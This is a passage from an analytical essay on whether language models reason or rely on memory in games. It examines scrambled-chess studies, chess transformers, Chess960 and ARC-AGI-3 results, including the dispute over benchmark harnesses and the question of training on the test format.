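*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested several disguises of this kind on tic-tac-toe, with each model playing 100 games per version. The models' play stayed largely the same across versions. They often recognised the original game behind the milder disguises, so they could have translated the position back and used what they remembered. But they recognised it much less often behind the heavier disguises, and their play changed little there too, which is decent evidence that they weren't just recalling positions. The same models still made mistakes in ordinary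 tic-tac-toe, and the results suggest that faulty recall wasn't the main reason.

These results are consistent with the swapped-pieces experiment. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a model to work out during play without relying on memory. But a player can't deduce chess openings or the geography of Kanto, the region where FireRed takes place, from the current board or screen.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether models can discover hidden rules in text adventures. A player might guess from ordinary words that defeating a guardian requires a weapon, but in one condition the researchers replaced the names with meaningless syllables. Qwen3.5-27B showed no significant difference on one family of tasks and did slightly better with the nonsense names on the other, perhaps because ordinary words had suggested wrong guesses. Only one model was tested this way, but the result shows that removing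 familiar cues doesn't necessarily make a game harder.

People in the same study generally succeeded at the game, but they used extra actions because they mistyped names, went to the wrong place or tried things out. Those who never worked out the rule generally couldn't finish efficiently. So some wasted movement is normal in an unfamiliar game, and Fable 5's detours in the Rocket warehouse would be easier to judge if we knew how often first-time human players got lost there.

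A tester can also tell the model what has changed. *Witness* (2026) uses puzzle games with hidden rules and gives the model either a card stating the rules or general advice of the same length. Both explain the controls. With the card, Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 points higher and solved every level, so its difficulty had been discovering the rules. Another model still struggled with the card, so discovering the rules was not its only problem. Pokémon hacks would allow a similar test, such as giving Fable 5 a map of Five Island. If it then progressed as fast as it did in FireRed, a lack of directions would explain most of the gap. If it still got lost, the problem would be reading the screen or following the map.

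Comparing models with human players is also the best way to address the complaint that altered games punish sensible habits. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from house to house in Pokémon Brown's starting town, which is reasonable for anyone who knows the official games. Its more serious failure was that it never looked elsewhere. A fair comparison would use people who have played the official games but not the hack, because they would start with the same expectations as the model. If they also spent their first ten minutes searching the wrong houses, a similar delay in the model would not be evidence of poor reasoning.

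## What do unfamiliar chess positions show?

Most altered Pokémon games differ from the originals in several ways at once, and each comparison rests on only one or two runs. In chess, a tester can keep the rules the same, generate hundreds of positions ranging from very common to almost certainly new, and score every move with a chess program. Pleiss and colleagues did this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

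### Three sets of 500 positions

The familiar positions are well-known openings from master games, and the near-distribution ones come from random moves played from the normal starting position. For the third set, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, then discarded impossible positions and any in which the game was already over. As in the test with swapped knights and bishops, the pieces stand on different squares but move by the normal rules.

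Each model received the position as a line of text listing what was on each row of the board, and had to reply with its best move and a short reason. In one scrambled position, White was in check and could get a large advantage by moving the king. GPT-3.5 ignored the check and promoted a pawn. GPT-4o tried to move the same pawn five squares sideways. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also ignored the check, but with moderate reasoning it chose a legal capture that lost the advantage.

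The researchers scored the moves with Stockfish, a superhuman chess program that evaluates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is

loss = min(max(0, *before* − *after*), 1000),

where *before* and *after* are the program's evaluations from the moving player's point of view. If a player is half a pawn ahead (+50) and makes a move that leaves them a pawn behind (−100), the loss is 150. A loss under 10 means that the move was about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and a loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as walking into checkmate.

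To compare positions of different familiarity, Pleiss and colleagues define a generalisation gap:

gap = average loss on unfamiliar positions / average loss on familiar positions.

A model that plays equally well on familiar and unfamiliar positions has a gap of 1. The researchers add that this ratio is meaningful only if the model beats random play on the familiar positions. GPT-3.5, for example, has a gap of only about 1.7 on the scrambled boards because it plays very badly on familiar positions too.

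### How much did newer models improve?

The table gives average losses in centipawns, worked out from the averages and percentages in the study.

| Model | Familiar | Near-distribution | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (2025) | 12 | 72 | 299 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average centipawn loss fell by 70.7% on familiar positions, 35.2% on near-distribution ones and 9.1% on scrambled ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 69.9%, 10.8% and 5.7%. The absolute reductions were also largest on familiar positions and smallest on scrambled ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, for example, they were about 120, 60 and 50 centipawns.

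The PokéAgent organisers' argument lacks a measurement of the difference between two models at several levels of familiarity, and this comes close to providing one. If GPT-5 with minimal reasoning beat GPT-4o mainly because it was better at working out moves, its advantage should have persisted on the scrambled boards, but most of it disappeared. Subtracting one gain from the other, as in the comparison of scale gaps, would attribute at least 70 of the 120 centipawns to recall.

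That subtraction assumes that the sets are equally hard, and the last row of the table gives a strong reason to doubt it. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning beat GPT-4o by about 160 centipawns on familiar positions and 600 on scrambled ones, so the same method would put recall's contribution at −440, which is meaningless. A model that already plays the openings well has little room to improve on familiar positions. The cap of 1,000 can also hide progress among weak models. GPT-3.5 made a legal move on only about 4% of scrambled boards, and a model that understood a position better but still chose an illegal move would have scored no better on it.

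A model's generation is also a poor proxy for its size. OpenAI has not published how many parameters these models have, and successive generations also differ in training data, architecture and later training. GPT-4o may have beaten GPT-3.5 in the openings because it was larger, or because it had trained on more chess. Pleiss and colleagues mostly describe the trend as one across generations, though in places they treat it as evidence about scaling. Running Gemma 3's different sizes on the same 1,500 positions would be a better test, since those models at least belong to one family. The small ones might break the rules so often that their scores would all be near 1,000, but the researchers suggest letting the model choose from a list of legal moves to avoid this.

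The study's claim that progress is slowing depends on limiting GPT-5 to minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss on scrambled boards was 67% lower than GPT-4o's, compared with a 9% improvement in the previous step. This compares a model that generated thousands of reasoning tokens with one that had no reasoning setting and answered immediately, but the ability to use those tokens was a large part of what had changed between the two models.

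### Does reasoning mainly amplify memory?

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on near-distribution ones and 65% on scrambled ones. The generalisation gap between familiar and scrambled positions widened from about 16 to about 25. Pleiss and colleagues infer that current models' written reasoning mainly amplifies what they have memorised and does much less to help them reason from first principles.

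The percentages don't fit this reading very well, because the largest relative gain came on the near-distribution positions, which the model had probably never seen. The absolute gains contradict it, since reasoning reduced the loss per move by about 40 centipawns on familiar positions, 420 on near-distribution ones and 547 on scrambled ones.

Neither measure is clearly the right one. The absolute gain favours scrambled boards, because GPT-5 was losing only 51 centipawns on familiar positions and so could not have gained 547 there. The ratio has the opposite bias, because once a model is nearly perfect on familiar positions, removing a few more centipawns of loss there can double the ratio, even if the model has improved enormously elsewhere. Whichever measure is used, GPT-5 played much better on scrambled boards when it reasoned, but it still played them badly, losing an average of 299 centipawns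 per move, or about the value of a knight or bishop.

The researchers' other argument is about efficiency. GPT-5 used an average of 3,426 tokens on familiar positions, 11,800 on near-distribution ones and 16,953 on scrambled ones. Dividing the percentage improvement by the number of tokens gives 22.5% per thousand tokens for the familiar set, 7.2% for the near-distribution set and 3.8% for the scrambled set. But an improvement can't exceed 100%, so at 16,953 tokens even flawless play would have scored 5.9% per thousand. The measure mostly reflects how many more tokens the model used on unfamiliar positions. In centipawns saved per thousand tokens, the figures are about 12 for the familiar set, 36 for the near-distribution set and 32 for the scrambled set.

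The case that the models rely on memory weakens further when illegal moves are excluded. The study's appendix gives the average loss on legal moves alone, based on answers the models also wrote in a second notation.

| | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 26 | 9 | 65% |
| Near-distribution | 292 | 70 | 76% |
| Scrambled | 537 | 186 | 65% |

By this measure, reasoning brought as large a relative improvement on scrambled boards as on familiar ones. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5 found a legal move on 35% of scrambled boards with minimal reasoning and 88% with moderate reasoning, so the two averages cover different positions. Still, if reasoning worked mainly by improving recall, it should improve move quality noticeably less on scrambled boards, where there was little to recall.

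Scrambled boards may simply be harder to play. Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network engine trained by playing against itself, had two seconds for each position. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns on its best set to 53.7 on its worst. If those were the familiar and scrambled sets, as seems likely, its generalisation gap was about 14, close to the 16 of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. This doesn't establish that scrambled boards are harder, since Leela's training games presumably looked much more like normal chess. But an engine can evidently have a large gap and still play superbly on both kinds of position.

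Pleiss and colleagues tried to correct for difficulty by dividing each model's loss on legal moves by the loss from choosing legal moves at random. Performance still declined as positions became less familiar, and on the scrambled boards the GPT models without extra reasoning did no better than chance. This correction accounts for how much a random move loses in each set of positions, but not for how hard it is to find a good move. Scrambled boards also mostly test short-range calculation, as the researchers acknowledge, because they lack the pawn structures that long-term plans depend on.

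Most of the results come from models with reasoning turned down or off. The three GPT generations, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 all ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and only GPT-5 had a second run with more reasoning. The steep decline was therefore measured mainly in models that had to answer almost immediately.

### Why are illegal moves better evidence?

An illegal move is harder to excuse than a weak one. The table shows how often two of the models broke the rules.

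| Model | Familiar | Near-distribution | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Choosing a strong move on a strange board might be difficult for anyone, but checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and no judgement. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should slow down on an unfamiliar board but still make legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players to compare with, but they cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan on spotting double checks. Unfamiliar symbols for the pieces slowed both experts and novices, but both groups still made errors less than 1% of the time. That task was simpler than finding a legal move on a full board.

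Claude's illegal-move rate needs a correction for output format. The researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens and asked for only a short structured answer. On 200 of the 500 scrambled boards, Claude wrote out its reasoning first and hit the limit. Those replies counted as illegal unless they contained a legal move. Without those 200 replies, Claude's illegal-move rate on scrambled boards was 54.3%, close to Gemini's. The excluded boards may have been unusually hard, so 54.3% could be too low, but the apparent difference between the two models deserves little weight.

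A bigger complication is that the player to move was in check on 54% of the scrambled boards, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the near-distribution ones. Suppose a model knows how every piece moves but never notices a check. If 30 moves look possible and only three deal with the check, it will break the rules about 90% of the time. In a quiet opening, it will hardly ever break them, even though its knowledge of the rules is the same.

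Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of illegal moves on scrambled boards occurred in positions with a check. The researchers argue that judging legality is no harder on these boards, but their breakdown makes that difficult to accept. Check isn't the whole explanation, because in positions without one, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% in the near-distribution set to 51.7% in the scrambled set, and the other models' rates rose too.

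The same breakdown is rather favourable to reasoning. With moderate effort, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the near-distribution set. On scrambled boards, it made illegal moves in 21.9% of positions where it was in check but only 0.9% of the others, or about two of 230. So it followed the rules nearly perfectly when it was not in check, even on boards that almost certainly appear nowhere in its training data. Failing one time in five when in check is still poor for a model that used an average of nearly 17,000 tokens per board.

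Some of the illegal moves may come from misreading the board. A common opening position probably reaches the model as familiar chunks of text, while a scrambled one may break into fragments that were rare in its training data. Pleiss and colleagues count this as part of the failure to generalise, since a system that could fall back on reading character by character would still be able to read the position. That is defensible, but a model that misreads the board may apply the rules correctly to the wrong position, much as models with poor vision walk into walls when playing Pokémon. Giving the position as a plain list of pieces and squares would help to separate errors in reading the board from errors in applying the rules.

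### Small networks on strange boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided the problem of secret training data by training their own network. It has 270 million parameters and learned only chess, from about 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's choice of move. Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour, so that they could test the network on those kinds of position.

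The network made legal moves in all of the familiar positions and in at least 96% of positions in most of the unfamiliar categories. On the most extreme boards, where White had up to 15 knights and four rooks, it made legal moves 90% of the time. This is much better than the language models did on scrambled boards, even though the network writes out no reasoning. However, the extreme boards are easier in one respect, because Black has only a king and can never put White in check. Like the language models, the network had trouble with danger to the king. Its only illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles were four attempts to move a piece that was shielding its own king.

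Move quality declined more. The network matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary test positions, about 30% of those with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and 2% of the extreme boards. Its accuracy on puzzles, which usually have only one good move, barely declined, from 70.5% to 67.7%. Exact matching counts a move as wrong even if it is almost as good as Stockfish's first choice, which may explain part of the difference.

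Move quality therefore declines here, as it did in the study by Pleiss and colleagues, but rule-following doesn't collapse as it did there. So a neural network can still follow the rules on unfamiliar boards. The results probably differ because this network was trained heavily on chess alone and had seen the input format hundreds of millions of times. But legal play on a new board doesn't show that a system chose its moves by reasoning. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that networks can choose moves at grandmaster level without explicit search. Of the 84 groups of chess studies they surveyed, 63 examined how moves are chosen and only 17 examined planning.

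### Chess960

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game, so memorised openings are of little use. Results for small networks depend heavily on the opponent. On the website Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network was rated 1550 at standard chess and 1571 at Chess960. But when Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third at standard chess and fifth at Chess960.

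Their explanation is that human players cannot use their memorised openings in Chess960 either, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. The Lichess rating compares the network with opponents who also play worse, so it hides the drop, as GXE can in Pokémon. Consistent with this, the earlier *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a 9-million-parameter network had a Lichess rating of 2054 at standard chess but only 1539 at Chess960, where its opponents were other programs. That network's smaller size may also have contributed to the drop.

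Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network still made legal moves about 96% of the time. It came last in the tournament but won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though it had never trained on Black's goal.

### Do newer language models still show the pattern?

Language models have become much better at ordinary chess since Pleiss and colleagues collected their data. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against chess engines with its reasoning set to high. They estimated Lichess ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for a median grandmaster. In 1,000 positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a serious mistake on its first move 87% of the time, and Gemini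 3.1 Pro did so 89% of the time.

Memorised openings can't account for this level of play. In games that Pleiss and colleagues simulated, positions quickly stopped matching the master database, so a model that could only recall known positions would have played badly by the middle of the game. But these positions still have normal pawn structures and pieces in sensible places, so they are near-distribution at most. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test scrambled boards.

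The gap between models was larger on harder positions. GPT-5.6 Luna, probably a smaller model than Sol, trailed it by 13 percentage points in positions from human games and by 28 on tactical puzzles. Better reasoning may explain the extra 15 points, since puzzles require accurate calculation, but Sol may also have remembered more of the puzzles, which come from Lichess's public collection.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids that problem with 100 new puzzles. A program plays six random moves for each side, then lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, and looks for positions where the player missed the only good move. Models can use up to a million tokens per puzzle. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40%. Five people, most of them strong club players or better, each tried a sample of 20 and scored between 40% and 75%.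 The samples were slightly harder for AI models, which scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set.

These human scores partly fill a gap in the graded study. They show that new positions can be difficult for experienced players with several minutes to think, so missing the best move isn't by itself a sign that a model relies on memory. The scores don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from novelty, because Epoch AI has no matching set of familiar puzzles.

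As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for the newest models on the three graded sets, though the positions and code are public. Running GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on them at high reasoning effort would show whether these models still have trouble with checks and how much of the decline in move quality remains. A useful fourth set would contain positions that are rare but reachable, with the same amount of material and about as many legal moves as the familiar ones. Games made up entirely of random legal moves could supply candidates, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking the board, already includes a collection of such games. Human players should take the same test, with enough time to check that their moves are legal.

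## How do models do at games nobody has played before?

A scrambled chess board still follows the rules of chess, and a Pokémon hack keeps the original's menus and battles, so a model can use what it already knows about those games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tried to remove that advantage with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games launched in March 2026. The foundation's own studio invented the games, which come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

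### How the games work

According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking longer. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only basic knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide.

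The public game ls20 is an example of what players have to work out. It opens on a maze. Pressing a key moves a coloured block, so the player can see what they control. A bar shrinks with each move, and when it runs out the player loses one of three lives. A corner of the screen shows a small pattern, and a box in the maze contains a similar one turned a different way. At first the block can't enter the box. When the block crosses a certain tile, the pattern in the corner rotates, and once the two patterns match, the box opens and the level ends. Later levels build on this idea. The Foundation calculated that random key presses win the first level one time in 355. It deliberately made opening levels easy, but on other levels it wanted random play to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

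The Foundation also checked that its games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The report describes no equivalent check against existing video games, although the designers tried to avoid resembling them. The games are therefore out-of-distribution in that their specific rules and goals are new, but they use familiar elements such as mazes and matching patterns.

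Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test and doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all.

The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

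### What a score means

A player gets a score for each completed level by comparison with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>).

Here *a* is the number of actions the player took, and *h* is roughly the median number for the people who completed that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A cap stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others.

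Because the ratio is squared, a model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores only 25%. But inefficiency alone can't explain the scores of under 1% at launch. The Foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just before that limit would still score (1/5)<sup>2</sup> = 4%.

*Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for exploring unknown environments, reports that the public games have 183 levels, so a typical game has about seven. The first level of a seven-level game is worth 1/28 of that game's score, or 3.6%. A model that cleared the first level of one game in seven at human speed, and no other levels, would score about 0.5% overall.

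### From 0.5% to 100%

The best frontier model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok-4.20 0.1%. The table shows scores on the semi-private games since then. They come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 4 December results reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
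|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model selects. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% without naming the harness, but it presumably comes from an adapter, since the model scored lower with the standard harness.

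ARC Prize has changed the default prompt in its standard harness to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It announced the change in a thread about an earlier model, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Because of this change, small differences between the spring scores and later ones mean little.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before it released Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots, yet it scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company attributed the low score to two features of the harness. After each action, the harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

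One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 screens in the conversation. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes people about 50 actions, so the start of a level could drop out of the conversation before the model reaches the end.

OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning between moves and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, about 10 points more than Sol. The company had an interest in the result, and it didn't report how much each change contributed. But it is plausible that the original settings held Sol back, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle with ls20.

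In a reply reported by The Decoder, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This was a change from March, when the Foundation planned to report official scores without any harness, arguing that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help with a new task. The Decoder also compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's score comes from the easier public games and Claude's from the withheld ones.

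A worse mismatch followed Astra's release, when many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two models had used different harnesses, and that The Next Web, which published the article, had itself published the comparison without mentioning this. With the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. That is far more than the 25 points Sol gained from OpenAI's settings, although that gain was measured on the public games. The standard harness had made the models look worse than they were, but the models had also improved a lot.

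Which model comes first still depends on the harness. In the December results, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by 2 with an adapter. Both tests are defensible, since the standard harness rewards good note-taking, which is a real skill, and the adapter is closer to how people play and how companies deploy their models.

ARC Prize also varied Astra's reasoning effort. With the standard harness, raising it from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra scored over 98% at both settings. Constantin notes that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting switched off private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so its benefit must have come from the rest of the retained history. The model may have reasoned in its visible replies instead, or it may have learned to handle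 this kind of game with very little written reasoning, which would fit with a lot of practice on similar games.

### What the early failures showed

The Foundation read the launch scores as support for a view of language models it had held for some time. According to its report, models reason well only in fields that their training data cover and where answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't limited in this way by knowledge of a field. A model that could finish Pokémon but not a game that has no walkthrough would fit this view well.

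Sol's improvement is hard to reconcile with the strong version of that claim, because OpenAI added no information about the games. Other evidence suggested that models from the spring could do better. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method reached 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the withheld games in ARC Prize's test.

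That 99% is less impressive than it looks, partly because the team reran any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80% with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher score. More importantly, people who build a harness can study the public games first. To make this point, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. So the model could read the grid well enough to win, but the strategy that helped it on TR87 didn't help on BP35.

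Astra's result is much better evidence. Astra played games that were not public, through an adapter that contained no advice about them, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It beat OpenAI's estimate for the average person even with the standard harness, although that estimate was for the easier public games. Frontier models can now work out the rules of unseen games, at least when nothing moves between turns, a clear signal marks the end of each level, and they have unlimited time to think.

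### Has the format become familiar?

Each withheld game may be new, but by September developers had had six months to prepare for the format, with 25 example games and a fast game engine. A company could have used a model to write thousands of similar games and then trained on them with reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether a player has won, and this would be another case of training on the test task.

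The Foundation itself believes that something like this happened to the first two ARC benchmarks. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The Foundation encodes the colours as numbers, with 3 for green. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)", although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model had evidently learned the code in training. This shows that the format was familiar, but it isn't a sign of cheating, since ARC puzzles have been online since 2019.

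The evidence is more circumstantial for ARC-AGI-3, and nobody appears to have published anything as strong as the colour code. The Decoder noted in July that Anthropic had not explained the jump in Opus 5's score, and called targeted training plausible.

Systems built for a particular benchmark show how much preparation can help. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that ran offline on games its builders had never seen. On the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. It can't have had much general knowledge, so its score must have come mostly from practice on the format.

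Memorising the public games is a less likely explanation for the recent scores, because a model that scores 99.9% on the withheld games can't be relying on the public ones for its answers. Sol did worse on the withheld games (7.8%) than on the public ones (13.3%), but this is weak evidence of memorisation because the Foundation made the public games easier. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one competition entrant found that local tests on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard.

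Leakage of the withheld games is harder to rule out. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges a small risk of it, because testing commercial models over the internet sends the semi-private games to each company's servers. There is no evidence that any company trained on them. The fully private set would be a safer test, but the Foundation reserves it for the competition.

Defenders of the scores can accept that the models had practised and still argue that they reasoned. Practice might teach a model to try each key once, note what changes and test its guesses, but the model must still work out which tile rotates the pattern in a game it has never seen. ARC Prize's analysis describes Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and tracking them in its own shorthand. In the game s5i5, for example, its notes recorded which way a hub was facing and how long the mechanisms were.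 This is what reasoning about a new game should look like, though s5i5 is presumably a public game, as ARC Prize keeps the others secret.

These notes also impressed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Models from Google and Anthropic have since passed 97% too, so the result isn't peculiar to Astra. But they all took the same test, so their scores don't show whether the ability carries over to a different kind of game.

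OpenAI offers one example from outside the format. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But this is a single win, and the game is a sequel, so it was partly familiar. The Foundation plans to launch a better test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. If models that score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 start near zero on ARC-AGI-4 with their memory intact, practice on the format probably mattered a great deal. That result wouldn't be conclusive, because the new tasks are also meant to be harder.

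### Games that a model invents

A tester can also generate new games automatically, so that developers have no fixed set to prepare for. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma et al., 2025) introduced gg-bench, in which a language model invents two-player games and writes the code for them. Other programs learn each game by playing against themselves, then serve as opponents for the tested models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31–36%.

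These models are old now, and the test measures something different from ARC-AGI-3. gg-bench gives the player the rules and a list of legal moves, so the player doesn't have to discover the rules, and the difficulty is in choosing good moves. The games may also be less original than those a human studio designs, because a language model that invents a board game is likely to recombine ones it has read about. But a tester can generate new games after a model's training has ended, so they can't have leaked into its training data.

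Running one system on several collections of games would address Marcus's question more directly. *VISTA* (2026) is set up for this. Its harness uses nearly the same short prompt for ARC-AGI-3 and two other collections, GameWorld and AI GameStore. The prompt asks the model to keep an account of how the game works that it can revise. The main difference is that GameWorld gives the player the objective.

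### Do large models keep their lead in new games?

The PokéAgent organisers' argument from the gap between large and small models works only for a game in which recall helps little, and ARC-AGI-3 is closer to that than Pokémon is. The table gives ARC Prize's scores for three Claude models, ordered from smallest to largest judging by their names and prices, and for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

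| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet leads Haiku by 7.5 points on the oldest test, 22.6 on the next and 69.6 on the newest. The organisers would predict this pattern, since the gap is widest on the least familiar test. If the games in the newest test were really unseen, remembered walkthroughs can't explain the gap there.

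Still, each ARC benchmark is harder than the one before, which could widen the gap by itself. Squaring the efficiency ratio exaggerates the gap further. If two models finish every level, one with as many actions as a human and the other with three times as many, they score 100% and 11%.

Inkling 2 Small is a bigger problem for the argument. It nearly matches Sonnet on both older tests but scores 70 points lower on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at inferring rules from coloured grids doesn't explain the gap. Sonnet may have had more training on long tasks or similar games, or it may have had a better harness, since ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness each model used. The harness alone raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 70-point gap, though a weaker model could depend on it more.

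The gg-bench results are also evidence against size being the main cause. o3-mini, a small model judging by its name, won at least three times as often as GPT-4o in games that were new to both. As with Grok-3 Mini in Pokémon battles, the model that reasoned before moving did better than one that was probably larger. Because the games were new, o3-mini can't have used its extra reasoning to recall facts about them, so this is better evidence for reasoning than the Pokémon comparison.

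A cleaner experiment would give Haiku, Sonnet and Fable the same practice on similar games, then run all three on the withheld games with both harnesses. Only Anthropic could provide the practice, but ARC Prize could run the rest now. If Haiku stayed near 3% with its reasoning preserved, the harness would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.
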